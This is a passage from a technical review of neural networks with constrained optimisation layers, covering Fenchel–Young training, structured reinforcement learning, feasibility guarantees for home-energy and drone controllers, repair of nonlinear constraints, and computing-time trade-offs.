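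The gradient is simple. Raising one score slightly raises the highest total by the same amount if the best decision includes that option, and otherwise has no effect. The gradient of the maximum is therefore the best decision itself, and the gradient of its average is the average decision:

$$\nabla_\theta L=y_\varepsilon(\theta)-\bar y.$$

Training lowers the scores of options that the solver chooses more often than they appear in the target, and raises the scores of options that it chooses less often.

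Suppose the target is A–B, while the scores above lead to B–A. The program draws noise once, and the solver still returns B–A. The gradient is then 1 for each of the two options in B–A, −1 for each of the two in A–B, and 0 for the two options that involve C. With a step size of 0.5, the scores change as follows:

| | 1 to A | 2 to B | Total A–B | 1 to B | 2 to A | Total B–A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
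| Start | 9 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| After one step | 9.5 | 3.5 | 13 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 14 |
| After two steps | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

After two such steps, the solver returns the target. Some noisy draws still produce other assignments, so training continues and builds up a margin.

The loss is convex in the scores. If the scores are a weighted sum of known features, the loss is also convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This no longer holds with a deep network. Schiffer and colleagues recommend always starting with the linear model, even if only mediocre targets are available. If the linear model doesn't learn, the likely cause is a bug in the solver layer rather than unstable training.

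If the decision is to pick one option from a list and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), then $y_\varepsilon$ is exactly the softmax of the scores. The method extends softmax to problems with too many possible decisions to list.

Berthet and colleagues tested the loss on 10,000 images of terrain from the computer game Warcraft. Each image covered a 12 × 12 grid, and the task was to find the easiest path between opposite corners. The training data included the images and the correct paths, but not how hard each type of terrain was to cross. With a single noisy solver call per example, the network needed only a few passes through the data to predict paths accurately on new images. A network trained to output the path directly, by minimising squared error, did not produce valid paths.

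### Where the training signal comes from

The Fenchel–Young loss needs a target, which in imitation learning is an expert's decision. The expert is often a slow solver run in hindsight. For example, once the day is over, a taxi operator knows every request that came in and can compute what the fleet should have done. The network learns to make similar decisions from the information available when each decision has to be made.

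Imitation is fast and stable, but Schiffer and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, the hindsight expert may send a taxi to an empty suburb because a request is about to appear there. If nothing in the network's input indicates that the request is coming, the network learns little from copying the move, and the best decision under uncertainty may be quite different. Second, the network trains only on situations the expert encountered, so after a few mistakes of its own, it may face situations for which its training included no example of a good decision.

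Cost minimisation does away with the expert. It requires past situations, what happened in each of them, and a formula for the cost of any decision. SPO+ is one such method. For costs that are not linear, Schiffer and colleagues describe an approach by Bouvier and colleagues from 2025 that alternates between two steps:

- For each past situation, a solver looks for a decision that would have been cheap and that also scores well under the current network. Averaging over noisy scores gives a target.
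- The network trains on these targets with the Fenchel–Young loss.

Repeating the two steps moves the targets away from pure hindsight and towards decisions the network can reach with what it observes. The method needs a solver that can handle the true cost function once all uncertain quantities are known, and some problems are too hard even then. Another difficulty arises when the records show only the cost of the decision taken, because the operator can't tell what an alternative would have cost. Schiffer and colleagues consider this case largely unsolved.

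Reinforcement learning needs only a reward after each decision, and the easiest way to apply it is to treat the solver as part of the environment. *RL-PaO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that plans Osaka University's electricity use a day ahead. The network forecasts solar output, a mixed-integer solver turns the forecast into a schedule, and the reward combines the actual cost with the forecasting error. In a held-out test year, costs were 12.1% lower than with predict-then-optimise and 9.4% lower than with a network trained on a weighted sum of forecasting error and cost.

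In this system, the network's output sets an upper limit on solar power in the constraints rather than entering the objective. This weakens the usual feasibility guarantee. The schedule is feasible if solar power reaches the forecast level, but if the forecast is too high, the schedule may rely on power that isn't available.

### Structured reinforcement learning

Treating the solver as part of the environment works less well for large discrete problems. The reward then changes in jumps as the scores change, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*, instead use a critic to construct a target for the Fenchel–Young loss. Each update has six steps:

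1. The network computes the scores $\theta$ for a stored situation.
2. The program adds noise to the scores, 40 times in most of the experiments, and the solver turns each noisy list into a feasible candidate $y_i$.
3. The critic estimates the return $Q(y_i)$ that would follow each candidate.
4. The program averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher estimates:

$$\bar y=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{Q(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q(y_j)/\tau}}.$$

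5. The network takes one training step on the Fenchel–Young loss with $\bar y$ as the target.
6. The critic takes one training step towards the rewards actually observed.

A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the average favour the best candidates more strongly. Suppose four noisy draws give B–A three times and A–B once, and the critic assigns B–A a value of 5 and A–B a value of 6. With $\tau=1$, the total weights are in the ratio $3e^5:e^6$, so the target is 52% B–A and 48% A–B. The network currently produces A–B in about 25% of noisy draws, so the update raises the scores for A–B. With $\tau=0.5$, the target would be 71% A–B.

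Using the feasible decision with the highest estimate as the target would mean maximising the critic over all feasible decisions, which is itself a hard optimisation problem because the critic is a neural network rather than a sum of scores. Evaluating 40 candidates is easy, but the target can then include only decisions that the noise happens to produce.

To explore during training, the policy also adds noise to the scores before the solver uses them, so even exploratory actions are feasible. Hoppe and colleagues prove that, for one-off decisions and a fixed critic, their update is a sampled version of an optimisation algorithm known to converge in a restricted setting. The proof doesn't cover the full method, in which the critic and the policy learn together over many time steps.

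### Benchmark results

Hoppe and colleagues compared the method with imitation learning and PPO on six problems. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, treated the solver as part of the environment. All three methods trained the same combination of network and solver, so every decision was feasible and the comparison isolates the effect of training. The table gives average test results over ten training runs, along with results for an expert and a simple rule. The results are costs, except in the last row.

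| Problem | Expert | Simple rule | Imitation | PPO | Structured RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path on a terrain image | 29.8 | 43.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Order of jobs on one machine | 152,670 | 168,738 | 154,399 | 162,892 | 154,388 |
| Vehicle schedules with random delays | 6,670 | 7,038 | 6,701 | 14,610 | 6,695 |
| Dispatching vehicles in waves | 25.5 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 32.5 | 27.3 |
| Paths to a moving target | 1,285 | 1,574 | 1,254 | 3,684 | 280 |
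| Choice of products to display (revenue) | 583 | 484 | 519 | 313 | 555 |

On the first four problems, structured reinforcement learning performed as well as imitation learning without needing an expert. The first three are one-off decisions, and there the program scored candidates with the actual cost function or simulated delays instead of a learned critic. These three problems therefore test the Fenchel–Young update more than the full algorithm.

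The results for PPO show that feasible decisions can still be poor. It did worse than the simple rule on four of the six problems, and on vehicle schedules with random delays its costs were about twice as high. Its results also varied much more between training runs. On the moving-target problem, the standard deviation of its test results was 47, compared with 0.6 for structured reinforcement learning.

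The largest gain was on the moving-target problem, where reinforcement learning achieved a 78% lower cost than imitation. A robot crosses a grid to reach a target, which then moves. Each cell has a cost, and crossing it also changes a multiplier that applies to all later costs. The expert knows the cell costs but ignores the multiplier, so it finds the lowest-cost path to the current target and can raise the cost of every later path. Imitation copied this strategy. The result shows that reinforcement learning can discover long-term effects that an expert misses, but a better expert would probably have narrowed the gap.

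In the display problem, a shop shows four of 20 products at a time, and each purchase makes the product more attractive to later customers. Structured reinforcement learning earned 7% more than imitation on the test data. Hoppe and colleagues report 8% in their text, which matches the training data. The expert, which knew exactly how customers choose, earned 5% more than structured reinforcement learning.

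The method's main drawback is that each update needs up to 61 solver calls, compared with 20 for imitation and two for PPO. On a laptop, training took 31 to 34 minutes for each of the three problems with repeated decisions, compared with 3 to 12 minutes for the other methods. The networks were small, in several cases just a weighted sum of features, and the results give little evidence of how the method would perform with large networks or with solvers that take minutes per call.

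### When choices affect each other

A sum of separate scores cannot express that two options are worth more together than apart. For example, a van that delivers one parcel to a street can deliver a second parcel there with almost no extra driving. The network can adjust both parcels' scores based on their addresses, but it has to set those scores before the solver decides which parcels go on the van.

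Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou (2026), in *EnerGNN*, replace the sum with a small neural network inside the solver's objective. The network uses the function $\max(0,z)$, which a mixed-integer solver can represent exactly with an additional 0-or-1 variable. This is enough to capture pairs. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 1 when the van takes the respective parcel, then

$$y_1y_2=\max(0,\;y_1+y_2-1),$$

which is 1 only if the van takes both. The solver then finds the feasible decision with the best value according to the learned objective.

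The network learns to rank a collection of ready-made decisions, some good, some poor and some infeasible. Training avoids vanishing gradients because it never passes a gradient through the solver. On three types of problem, all of the resulting decisions were feasible. In one of these, a supply chain for personalised cell therapies with 16 possible manufacturing sites, costs were on average within 0.05% of the best known solution, and the method was 17 times as fast as solving the whole problem directly. However, a larger learned objective adds variables that make each solver call harder, which can cancel out the gain in speed.

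Because the constraints are separate from what the network has learned, an operator can add or remove them without retraining. This is also true of a layer with simple scores. If a manufacturing site closes, for example, one new constraint keeps it out of every plan. The new plans are certain to be feasible, but they may be poor if the closure makes the remaining sites valuable in ways absent from the training data.

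## What exactly is guaranteed, and when does the guarantee fail?

A constrained optimisation layer guarantees that the executed decision satisfies the constraints as written, provided that four conditions hold:

- the constraints correctly describe the system;
- the measurements that go into them are right;
- the feasible set is not empty;
- the solver finishes in time.

None of these conditions concerns the neural network, so even with random weights, the house controller would keep the grid connection within 9.2 kW, though it would waste money. Unlike test results, the guarantee also covers untested situations, but it applies to one decision at a time.

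### When no decision is feasible

In the house studied by Ruddick and colleagues, the feasible set is empty if the household's peak load of 9,229 W occurs after dark when the battery is empty, because the load then exceeds the connection's limit by 29 W.

An overload of 0.3% may do no harm, but the problem is still infeasible, and a standard quadratic-programming solver returns an error code instead of a decision. The surrounding program must then handle the error. Layers that run a fixed number of steps, such as Πnet, need an extra check because they return numbers even when no feasible decision exists.

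One remedy is a slack variable, an extra number $s$ that measures how far the decision exceeds a limit. The solver may increase $s$, but at a price $M$:

$$\min_{u,\,s\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|u-\hat u\|^2+M s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{household}+\text{car}+\text{battery}\le 9.2+s.$$

At the household's peak, a high enough penalty $M$ switches the charger off and leaves the smallest possible overload, $s=0.029$ kW. On other evenings $s$ should be zero, and it is if $M$ is at least the multiplier of the grid limit. That multiplier was 2.1 in the earlier example, where the proposal was 7.4 kW for the car and 4.0 kW for the battery. With $M=1$, the layer would cut each device's power by only 1 kW, leaving an avoidable overload of 2.2 kW.

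If the penalty is $\tfrac{M}{2}s^2$ instead of $Ms$, a tiny overload adds almost nothing to the objective, so some overload remains at any finite $M$. In the same example, $M=100$ leaves an overload of 21 W.

Slack makes sense only for limits that the system can physically exceed. An empty battery can't discharge, so adding slack to the constraint that enforces this would produce a plan the hardware can't carry out.

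The alternative is a fallback policy, a simple rule that takes over when the solver finds no acceptable decision. The house's safety layer can use one if the designer has a rule known to be safe. A natural choice is to switch off the charger and let the battery cover as much of the load as it can. The same rule can take over if the solver crashes or misses its deadline.

A fallback policy can't create a feasible decision when none exists, as at the household's peak. The data have one reading every ten seconds, so if the peak lasts for a single reading, less than 0.1 Wh from the battery would cover the excess. An earlier decision to drain the battery completely therefore caused the overload, even though that decision satisfied every constraint at the time.

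### When waiting is allowed until it is too late

The same thing happens with deadlines. Suppose a car needs 20 kWh by 07:00 from a charger that delivers at most 7.4 kW. Charging at full power takes $20/7.4\approx 2.7$ hours, so the car must start charging by about 04:18. A layer that checks only the charger's power range accepts a proposal of zero power at 02:00, 04:00 and 04:30. By 04:30, the charger can deliver only 18.5 kWh before departure, and no later decision can make up the missing 1.5 kWh.

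To prevent this, the designer has to turn the target for 07:00 into a constraint on every earlier decision. Let $E$ be the energy the car still needs, in kWh, and $T$ the number of hours left. The target is within reach if $E\le 7.4\,T$. Charging at power $p$ for the next quarter of an hour keeps it within reach if

$$E-0.25\,p\ \le\ 7.4\,(T-0.25).$$

At 04:00 this still allows the charger to stay off. At 04:15 it requires at least 6 kW, and if the charger delivers only that minimum, it must run at full power from 04:30.

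As long as the target is reachable, charging at full speed satisfies the new constraint, so the feasible set never becomes empty. The states with $E\le 7.4\,T$ form a control-invariant set, meaning that from each one some permitted action keeps the system inside the set.

The boundary of such a set depends on the model behind it. In the car model of Ruddick and colleagues, only 95% of the energy reaches the battery, which moves the latest start to 04:09. Charging also slows from 7.4 kW to 1 kW as the 60 kWh battery fills. If the slowdown begins at 80% and the car needs its last 20 kWh, charging takes about five hours and must start by about 01:55. A layer based on the simple formula would enforce its constraint, but the car would still not be full at 07:00.

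The grid limit also affects how late the car can start charging. If the household may draw up to 4 kW all night and the battery can't help, the car can count on only 5.2 kW, so it must start by 03:09 even in the simple model. If the household's future load has no upper bound, no start time is certain to be early enough.

### A layer that always keeps a way back

The car's control-invariant set has a simple formula because charging at full speed is always the best way to avoid violating the constraints. A drone near a ceiling has a state of ten numbers describing its position, velocity and orientation. A table with 100 values for each number would have $10^{20}$ entries.

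Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the whole set. Their layer checks the current state by simulating a rescue from it:

1. The designer finds a small base set, such as the states close to hovering at a height of 2 m, and proves that a simple controller keeps the drone inside it.
2. A network learns to steer the drone from other states into the base set, as quickly as possible and without breaking a limit. Together, this network and the simple controller form the backup policy.
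3. At each decision, the layer simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over now, for the next two seconds in the drone's case.
4. The layer calculates how the current action would change that simulated path. It then returns the action closest to the proposal that keeps the rescue possible.

Write $\Phi(x,t)$ for the state reached from $x$ after following the backup policy for $t$ seconds, $\mathcal S$ for the permitted states and $\mathcal B$ for the base set. The states from which the rescue works are

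$$\mathcal C_T=\{x:\ \Phi(x,t)\in\mathcal S\ \text{ for all } 0\le t\le T,\ \text{ and }\ \Phi(x,T)\in\mathcal B\}.$$

This set is control-invariant because the backup policy's action is always available. In the car example, the backup policy is to charge at full speed.

The learned part of the backup policy doesn't need to be verified, because the layer simulates its effect every time. A poorly trained network can rescue the drone from fewer states, which makes the layer more restrictive, but the guarantee still holds for those states.

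The constraints in the last step limit how fast a safety margin may shrink. If $m$ is a margin, such as the distance to the ceiling at some point on the simulated path, the action must satisfy

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\, m.$$

The experiments use $\alpha=4$ per second, so a margin of 0.5 m can shrink no faster than 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.05 m no faster than 0.2 m/s. The margin can therefore approach zero but never cross it. These constraints are linear in the action, so the layer solves a quadratic program, with four variables and 110 inequalities for the drone.

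Yun and colleagues prove that a system that starts in $\mathcal C_T$ never breaks a limit, whatever the task network proposes. The proof assumes an exact, deterministic model of the motion and exact enforcement of the constraints. Their software approximates exact enforcement, since it checks the simulated path at discrete moments and solves the quadratic program to a small tolerance, in at most 30 iterations.

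The layer was tested on two simulated tasks in which following the given path exactly would break a limit. A wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane while tracking a path that swung out to 2.5 m. A drone had to stay below a ceiling while tracking a loop whose top was 0.5 m above it. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation and the typical distance from the path (sideways distance for the vehicle). Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

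| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: distance | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian training | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL, filter kept on | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
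| New layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New layer, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Model predictive shielding also relies on a backup policy, but it switches to that policy instead of adjusting the proposal. With the large penalty, the worst ceiling violation was surprisingly small, at 4 mm. But nothing guaranteed that result, and the distance from the path was about twice that of the new layer with a learned backup.

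Learning the backup policy helped because it enlarged the set of states from which a rescue works. For the vehicle, that set grew from 23% to 33% of the states on a test grid. For drone states just below the ceiling, the share rose from 36% to 69%, so the drone could fly closer to it.

When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone policy, no episode was safe, because the task network had learned to rely on it. Adding the layer only after training made every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the policy was trained with it.

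All of these episodes began in states from which the rescue works, and they ran in a simulator that uses the same equations as the layer's model. The perfect scores therefore confirm that the software behaves as the theorem says it should, but they give little evidence about a real drone in gusty wind. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

### Repairing decisions under nonlinear constraints

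The layers described so far solve convex problems, for which solvers are reliable. With nonlinear constraints, such as those on voltages in a power grid, a solver can take a long time or fail. Three recent methods instead repair the proposal step by step and stop when the remaining violation is small. The result is usually close to feasible but is generally not the feasible decision nearest to the proposal.

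Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, add up the squared violations of all equations $h_i(u)=0$ and inequalities $g_j(u)\le 0$:

$$\phi(u)=\sum_i h_i(u)^2+\sum_j \max(0,\;g_j(u))^2.$$

The repair starts at the network's proposal and takes steps that reduce $\phi$. In the experiments, it uses L-BFGS, which chooses better steps than plain gradient descent by estimating how the slope of $\phi$ changes.

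*HardNet++* replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current point, corrects the point and repeats:

$$u\ \leftarrow\ u-J^\top\big(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}r(u).$$

The vector $r(u)$ lists the violations, with a zero for every satisfied constraint, and the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of all the constraints. With linear constraints and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the same as the original HardNet formula. The damping $\varepsilon$ keeps steps short, because a linear approximation is accurate only near the point where it is made. The damping also ensures that the inverse exists, even when there are more constraints than outputs.

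*SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) uses an update that is written differently but is algebraically identical for the same damping. The method differs in when it stops and how it trains. The repair runs until the violation falls below a user-chosen tolerance. Training starts with widened limits and gradually tightens them, because an untrained network's proposals can be far from feasible.

An example from Chu and colleagues shows the repair at work. A point must lie within 1.5 units of both $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the network proposes $(-1,0)$, which is 2 units from the second centre. The constraints limit the squared distances to 2.25. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the point moves as follows:

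| Pass | Point | Excess over 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1.000, 0) | 1.750 |
| 1 | (−0.571, 0) | 0.217 |
| 2 | (−0.508, 0) | 0.025 |
| 3 | (−0.501, 0) | 0.003 |

The nearest feasible point is $(-0.5,0)$. Each pass removes most of the remaining excess, but the point is still slightly outside the feasible set no matter when the repair stops. Without damping, the first pass would fail because the proposal is at the centre of the first disk, where the derivative of the first constraint is zero and $JJ^\top$ has no inverse.

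### When the repair converges

Nguyen and Donti prove convergence for the version with plain gradient descent. They assume that $\phi$ is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $L$. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\|\nabla\phi(u)\|^2\ \ge\ 2\mu\,\big(\phi(u)-\phi_{\min}\big)\quad\text{for some }\mu>0,$$

which rules out flat spots where the violation could still be reduced. If a feasible point exists, then $\phi_{\min}=0$ and each step multiplies $\phi$ by at most $1-\mu/L$, so the violation shrinks exponentially.

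*HardNet++* proves a similar result for its own update. It also assumes that the constraints change at a limited rate and that the damping exceeds $L/2$, where $L$ now refers to half the sum of squared violations. Chu and colleagues give no convergence theorem, but their update is identical, so the *HardNet++* result applies to it under the same assumptions.

These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-disk example, $L$ is 19.5 at the start, so the theorem requires damping above 9.75, but the repair converged with damping of 0.3. Nguyen and Donti also report good results on problems that violate their assumptions.

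The repair can also stop at an infeasible point. Suppose a vehicle must pass an obstacle at a sideways distance of at least 1 m, written as $y^2\ge 1$, and the network proposes $y=0$, straight through the obstacle. The derivative of $y^2$ is zero there, so all three methods leave the proposal unchanged. The repair also fails when the feasible set is empty, because it can at best return the point with the smallest violation. In both cases the program must check the remaining violation and switch to a fallback policy if that violation is too large.

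### What violations remain

The three papers used different test problems and measures, so the figures below show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

| Method | Test | Largest remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 2,000 problems of each type | 0.0034, summed over all equations |
| HardNet++ | 100 control problems, 500 passes each | 0.0041, for control limits of ±1 |
| SnareNet | 833 problems of each type | Below the chosen tolerance, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-12}$, in the main tests |

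Average violations were much smaller, around 0.0001 for FSNet. In the same tests on convex problems, networks trained with a fixed penalty had average total equation errors of about 0.1 to 0.2.

FSNet's repair step made its decisions feasible, but their quality depended on backpropagating through that step during training. On convex quadratic problems, blocking the gradient through the repair raised the average optimality gap from 0.015% to 14%, while constraint violations stayed negligible.

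On one set of problems, tightening SnareNet's tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-12}$ raised the time for the whole test set only from 0.33 to 0.80 seconds and left the optimality gap unchanged. However, the repair can end before it meets the tolerance, because it also stops when its steps become very small or when it reaches an iteration limit. In a test with heavier damping, the largest error was $1.2\times10^{-7}$, although the tolerance appears to have been $10^{-8}$.

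Whether a remaining violation matters depends on the units and the system. On the house's grid connection, 0.004 kW is just 4 W, and the designer can absorb it by tightening the solver's limit to 9.196 kW. Equality constraints leave no room for such a margin, because a deviation in either direction violates them. If a generation schedule falls slightly short of demand, another generator has to make up the difference.

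### Margins for wrong models and measurements

Even an exact solution can overload the connection if the numbers in the constraints are wrong. If the household draws 2.3 kW but the meter reads 2.0 kW, a decision exactly at the limit overloads the connection by 0.3 kW. The load can also rise after the solver has run. Ruddick and colleagues had to calibrate the heaters in their test houses because the power they requested differed from the power they measured. They describe their safety layer as safe only if the constraint function is accurate, and their hardware trial exceeded the grid limit.

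The simplest protection is to tighten the limit. If the meter can be wrong by up to 0.2 kW and the load can rise by up to 0.5 kW before the next correction, the solver should enforce $9.2-0.7=8.5$ kW. The connection then stays within 9.2 kW as long as the meter error and the load rise together do not exceed 0.7 kW.

A margin slows the car's charging on busy evenings and makes the feasible set empty more often. With an empty battery and no sun, the solver now finds no feasible setting whenever the household draws more than 8.5 kW, instead of 9.2 kW. A designer who widens the margin therefore relies more on slack variables or the fallback policy.

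A fixed margin is wasteful if the possible error depends on the situation. Robust constraint sets adapt it by requiring that an action work for every disturbance within a stated bound. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, built a projection layer on this principle. Their model of the system is

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+Gw,\qquad \|w\|\le\|Cx+Du\|,$$

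where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state and $w$ is an unknown disturbance, which can include errors in the model itself. The matrices $C$ and $D$ describe how large $w$ can be for a given state and action.

The goal here is stability, which means the system returns to its target state $x=0$. The layer measures distance from the target with $V=x^\top Px$ and permits only actions that make $V$ shrink at least at a set rate, $\dot V\le-\alpha V$, whatever the disturbance.

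Take a system with one state variable, $\dot x=u+w$, with $|w|\le 0.5\,|x|$, $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$. Since $\dot V=2x(u+w)$, the condition at $x=2$ is

$$4(u+w)\le -4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\le -1-w.$$

Without a disturbance, $u=-1$ would be enough. The worst disturbance is $w=1$, so the robust constraint is $u\le-2$. Closer to the target, at $x=0.2$, the extra push needed to cover the disturbance is 0.1 instead of 1.

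If the bound on $w$ does not depend on the action, the robust set is defined by a single linear inequality for any number of state variables, and the one-limit formula computes the projection. The set is never empty because it always contains the action of a simple linear controller, which the designer finds first and which is stable under the same bound.

Donti and colleagues tested the layer on five simulated systems, including a pendulum on a cart, a drone and a small power grid, with disturbances chosen to do the most damage within the bound. Policies with the layer stayed stable on all five. The same networks trained without it became unstable in most cases and had much larger losses in the rest. However, the layer did not guarantee good performance in the worst case. On the power grid, policies with the layer had eight to nine times the loss of the simple linear controller under these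 disturbances.

The bound on the disturbance can hold for only some states. For the pendulum and the drone, $w$ is the error of a linear approximation, which is small only near the target state. Donti and colleagues therefore started these systems in a smaller region, chosen so that they would stay where the bound holds as long as $V$ decreased.

If real disturbances are larger than the bound, the layer keeps returning actions without signalling that the guarantee no longer holds. A monitoring program can compare each predicted state with the next measurement, but it detects the error only afterwards. A bound estimated from data is also uncertain, because the data can miss rare, large disturbances. If the layer corrects the house's settings every five seconds and disturbances exceed the bound in only one of every 1,000 corrections, the bound is still exceeded about 17 times a day.

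## What does guaranteed feasibility cost in decision quality and computing time?

A constrained optimisation layer has costs of several kinds:

- The solver takes time at every decision.
- Training takes longer if it includes the solver, especially when gradients have to pass through it.
- Cautious constraints rule out good decisions along with bad ones.
- The correction can pick a mediocre decision from the feasible set.
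- Engineers have to write the constraints and keep them up to date.

### Time at each decision

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, measured the solver's share on a standard task for grid operators, which is to set each generator's output so that total cost is low and no line overloads. They trained a network with penalties for violations, then projected its proposals onto the feasible set. The table gives averages over 1,000 test problems per grid, all of which use a linear approximation of the power-flow equations. The cost gap compares each schedule's cost with that of the cheapest feasible schedule.

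| Nodes in grid | Time, network alone | Time, with projection | Cost gap, network alone | Cost gap, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 ms | 0.97 ms | −0.11% | 0.11% |
| 118 | 0.45 ms | 4.5 ms | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 300 | 0.48 ms | 11.3 ms | 0.02% | 0.56% |

Projection removed the violations on all three grids. The higher cost on the 300-node grid is not entirely a loss of quality, since the uncorrected schedules may have been cheap partly because they broke limits.

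Enforcing feasibility took far more time with the exact, nonlinear power-flow equations. Liu and colleagues ran a full solver whenever the network's proposal failed a check, which took 233 to 1,553 ms per problem, compared with 10 to 18 ms for the network alone. The proposals failed the check on every test problem, so the network did not reduce the number of solver calls. On the 300-node grid, the solver failed on 108 of the 1,000 problems.

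Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou found that enlarging the network inside their solver's objective could substantially increase solving time without improving the decisions. They suggest adding extra capacity to the part of the network that runs before the solver starts.

### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the household draws 4 kW, the battery is idle and the car needs 20 kWh. Electricity costs €0.05 per kWh for the next four hours and €0.10 after that. Under the full 9.2 kW grid limit, the car can charge at up to 5.2 kW, so it gets all 20 kWh at the low price, for €1.00.

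If the designer tightens the limit to 8.5 kW to allow for meter errors and sudden loads, the car can charge at only 4.5 kW. It gets 18 kWh in the cheap hours and the other 2 kWh at the higher price, which raises the bill by 10% to €1.10. The margin cuts the grid limit by 8% but the power available to the car by 13%, because the household still draws its 4 kW.

The first 0.2 kW of the margin costs nothing, because charging at 5 kW is enough to finish in four hours. Each further kilowatt moves 4 kWh into the expensive hours and adds €0.20. In a solver that minimises the bill, this rate is the multiplier of the grid limit. Most solvers report multipliers, so a designer can see what a slightly larger margin would cost. On an evening with a household load of 1 kW, full-speed charging brings the total to 8.4 kW and the margin costs nothing.

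### Why the nearest feasible decision need not be the best

Take the earlier proposal of 7.4 kW for the car and 4.0 kW for the battery, with 7.2 kW available for both. Suppose that a shortfall in the car's power matters three times as much as one in the battery's, so that the cost in cents is

$$C=3\,(7.4-u_1)^2+(4.0-u_2)^2.$$

| Car and battery | Distance from proposal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5.30 and 1.90 kW (nearest) | 2.97 kW | 17.6 cents |
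| 6.35 and 0.85 kW (best) | 3.32 kW | 13.2 cents |

The best decision is farther from the proposal but costs 25% less. An ordinary projection can't find that decision because it uses only distances, not costs.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, supply that information by weighting the distance. Their weights come from the curvature of the critic at the proposal:

$$W=-\nabla_u^2\,q(x,\hat u).$$

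If the critic's estimate falls steeply as one setting moves away from the proposal, the layer changes that setting less. In the example, the weights are in the ratio of three to one, and the weighted projection returns the best decision. Lin and Xu prove that this always works if the critic is correct and exactly quadratic and the proposal is at its peak. In general, the loss compared with the best feasible decision is at most

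$$\frac{L D^3}{3\mu^3},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the curvature changes, $D$ is the largest weighted correction considered and $\mu^2$ is the smallest curvature. The bound grows with the cube of the correction, so it says little about proposals far outside the feasible set. In a simulated quadrotor flight, the weighted projection followed the path more closely near obstacles than the ordinary one, with similar computing time.

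Gros and colleagues recommend searching the feasible set for the action with the best estimated value, which needs no weights. But Lin and Xu point out that this search is generally non-convex and can be too slow for real-time control. Projecting the critic's top-rated action onto the feasible set is also a problem, because a critic trained only on feasible actions may have its peak outside that set, where it had no data. There is little reason to choose the feasible action nearest to such a peak.

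Training with the layer in place can remove the loss in decision quality, because the network can learn to propose the best feasible decision, but it doesn't always learn to do this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes policies that keep triggering their filter and make the system oscillate.

### Why not drop the network?

Anyone with a solver and a list of constraints could give the solver an objective to minimise and do without the network. This objection is strong for linear problems, because a projection is a quadratic program with the same constraints as the original problem and so is rarely easier to solve. The projection by Liu and colleagues took 4.5 ms on the 118-node grid. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) reports that the commercial solver Gurobi found the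 optimal schedule for a 118-node grid in 4.4 ms. The computers and software differed, but the projection does not save much time.

The solver also handles changed conditions better. Liu and colleagues took networks trained on normal conditions and tested them on a heavily loaded version of the 118-node grid with different limits. An ordinary network's average error in generator output rose from 0.7% to 78%. Violations stayed low in the projected schedules, but only because the solver was given the new limits.

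Solvers are getting faster too. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) solves up to 16,384 quadratic programs at once on a graphics processor, up to 4.3 times as fast as a related solver on eight processor cores. In one learning task, training with it was 4.6 to 7.8 times as fast as with two other graphics-processor solvers. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports average speed-ups of about 4 to more than 10 times on single large problems at medium precision, but practically none on small ones. These gains help people who optimise directly as much as those who train through a layer.

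One reply to the objection is that networks with repair layers can solve very large numbers of similar problems quickly. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes using them for real-time risk assessment of a transmission grid, which requires solving many dispatch problems in a short time. According to the paper, the best conventional solvers could not have done this.

Decision quality can also suffer when an objective, such as the expected flight delays that Schiffer and colleagues describe, can't be written in a form that a solver can handle. A network can learn a substitute from data, but the best decision for the substitute may not be the best one for the real goal.

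The third reply is that a solver that optimises only the current step doesn't account for later prices. Suppose electricity costs €0.20 per kWh at 17:00 and €0.30 at 19:00. A solver that minimises the bill for the next 15 minutes discharges the battery at 17:00, although waiting until 19:00 would save another €0.10 per kWh. Finding the better plan requires a forecast and a model of how the house will behave over the next few hours. Model predictive control uses such a model to plan ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

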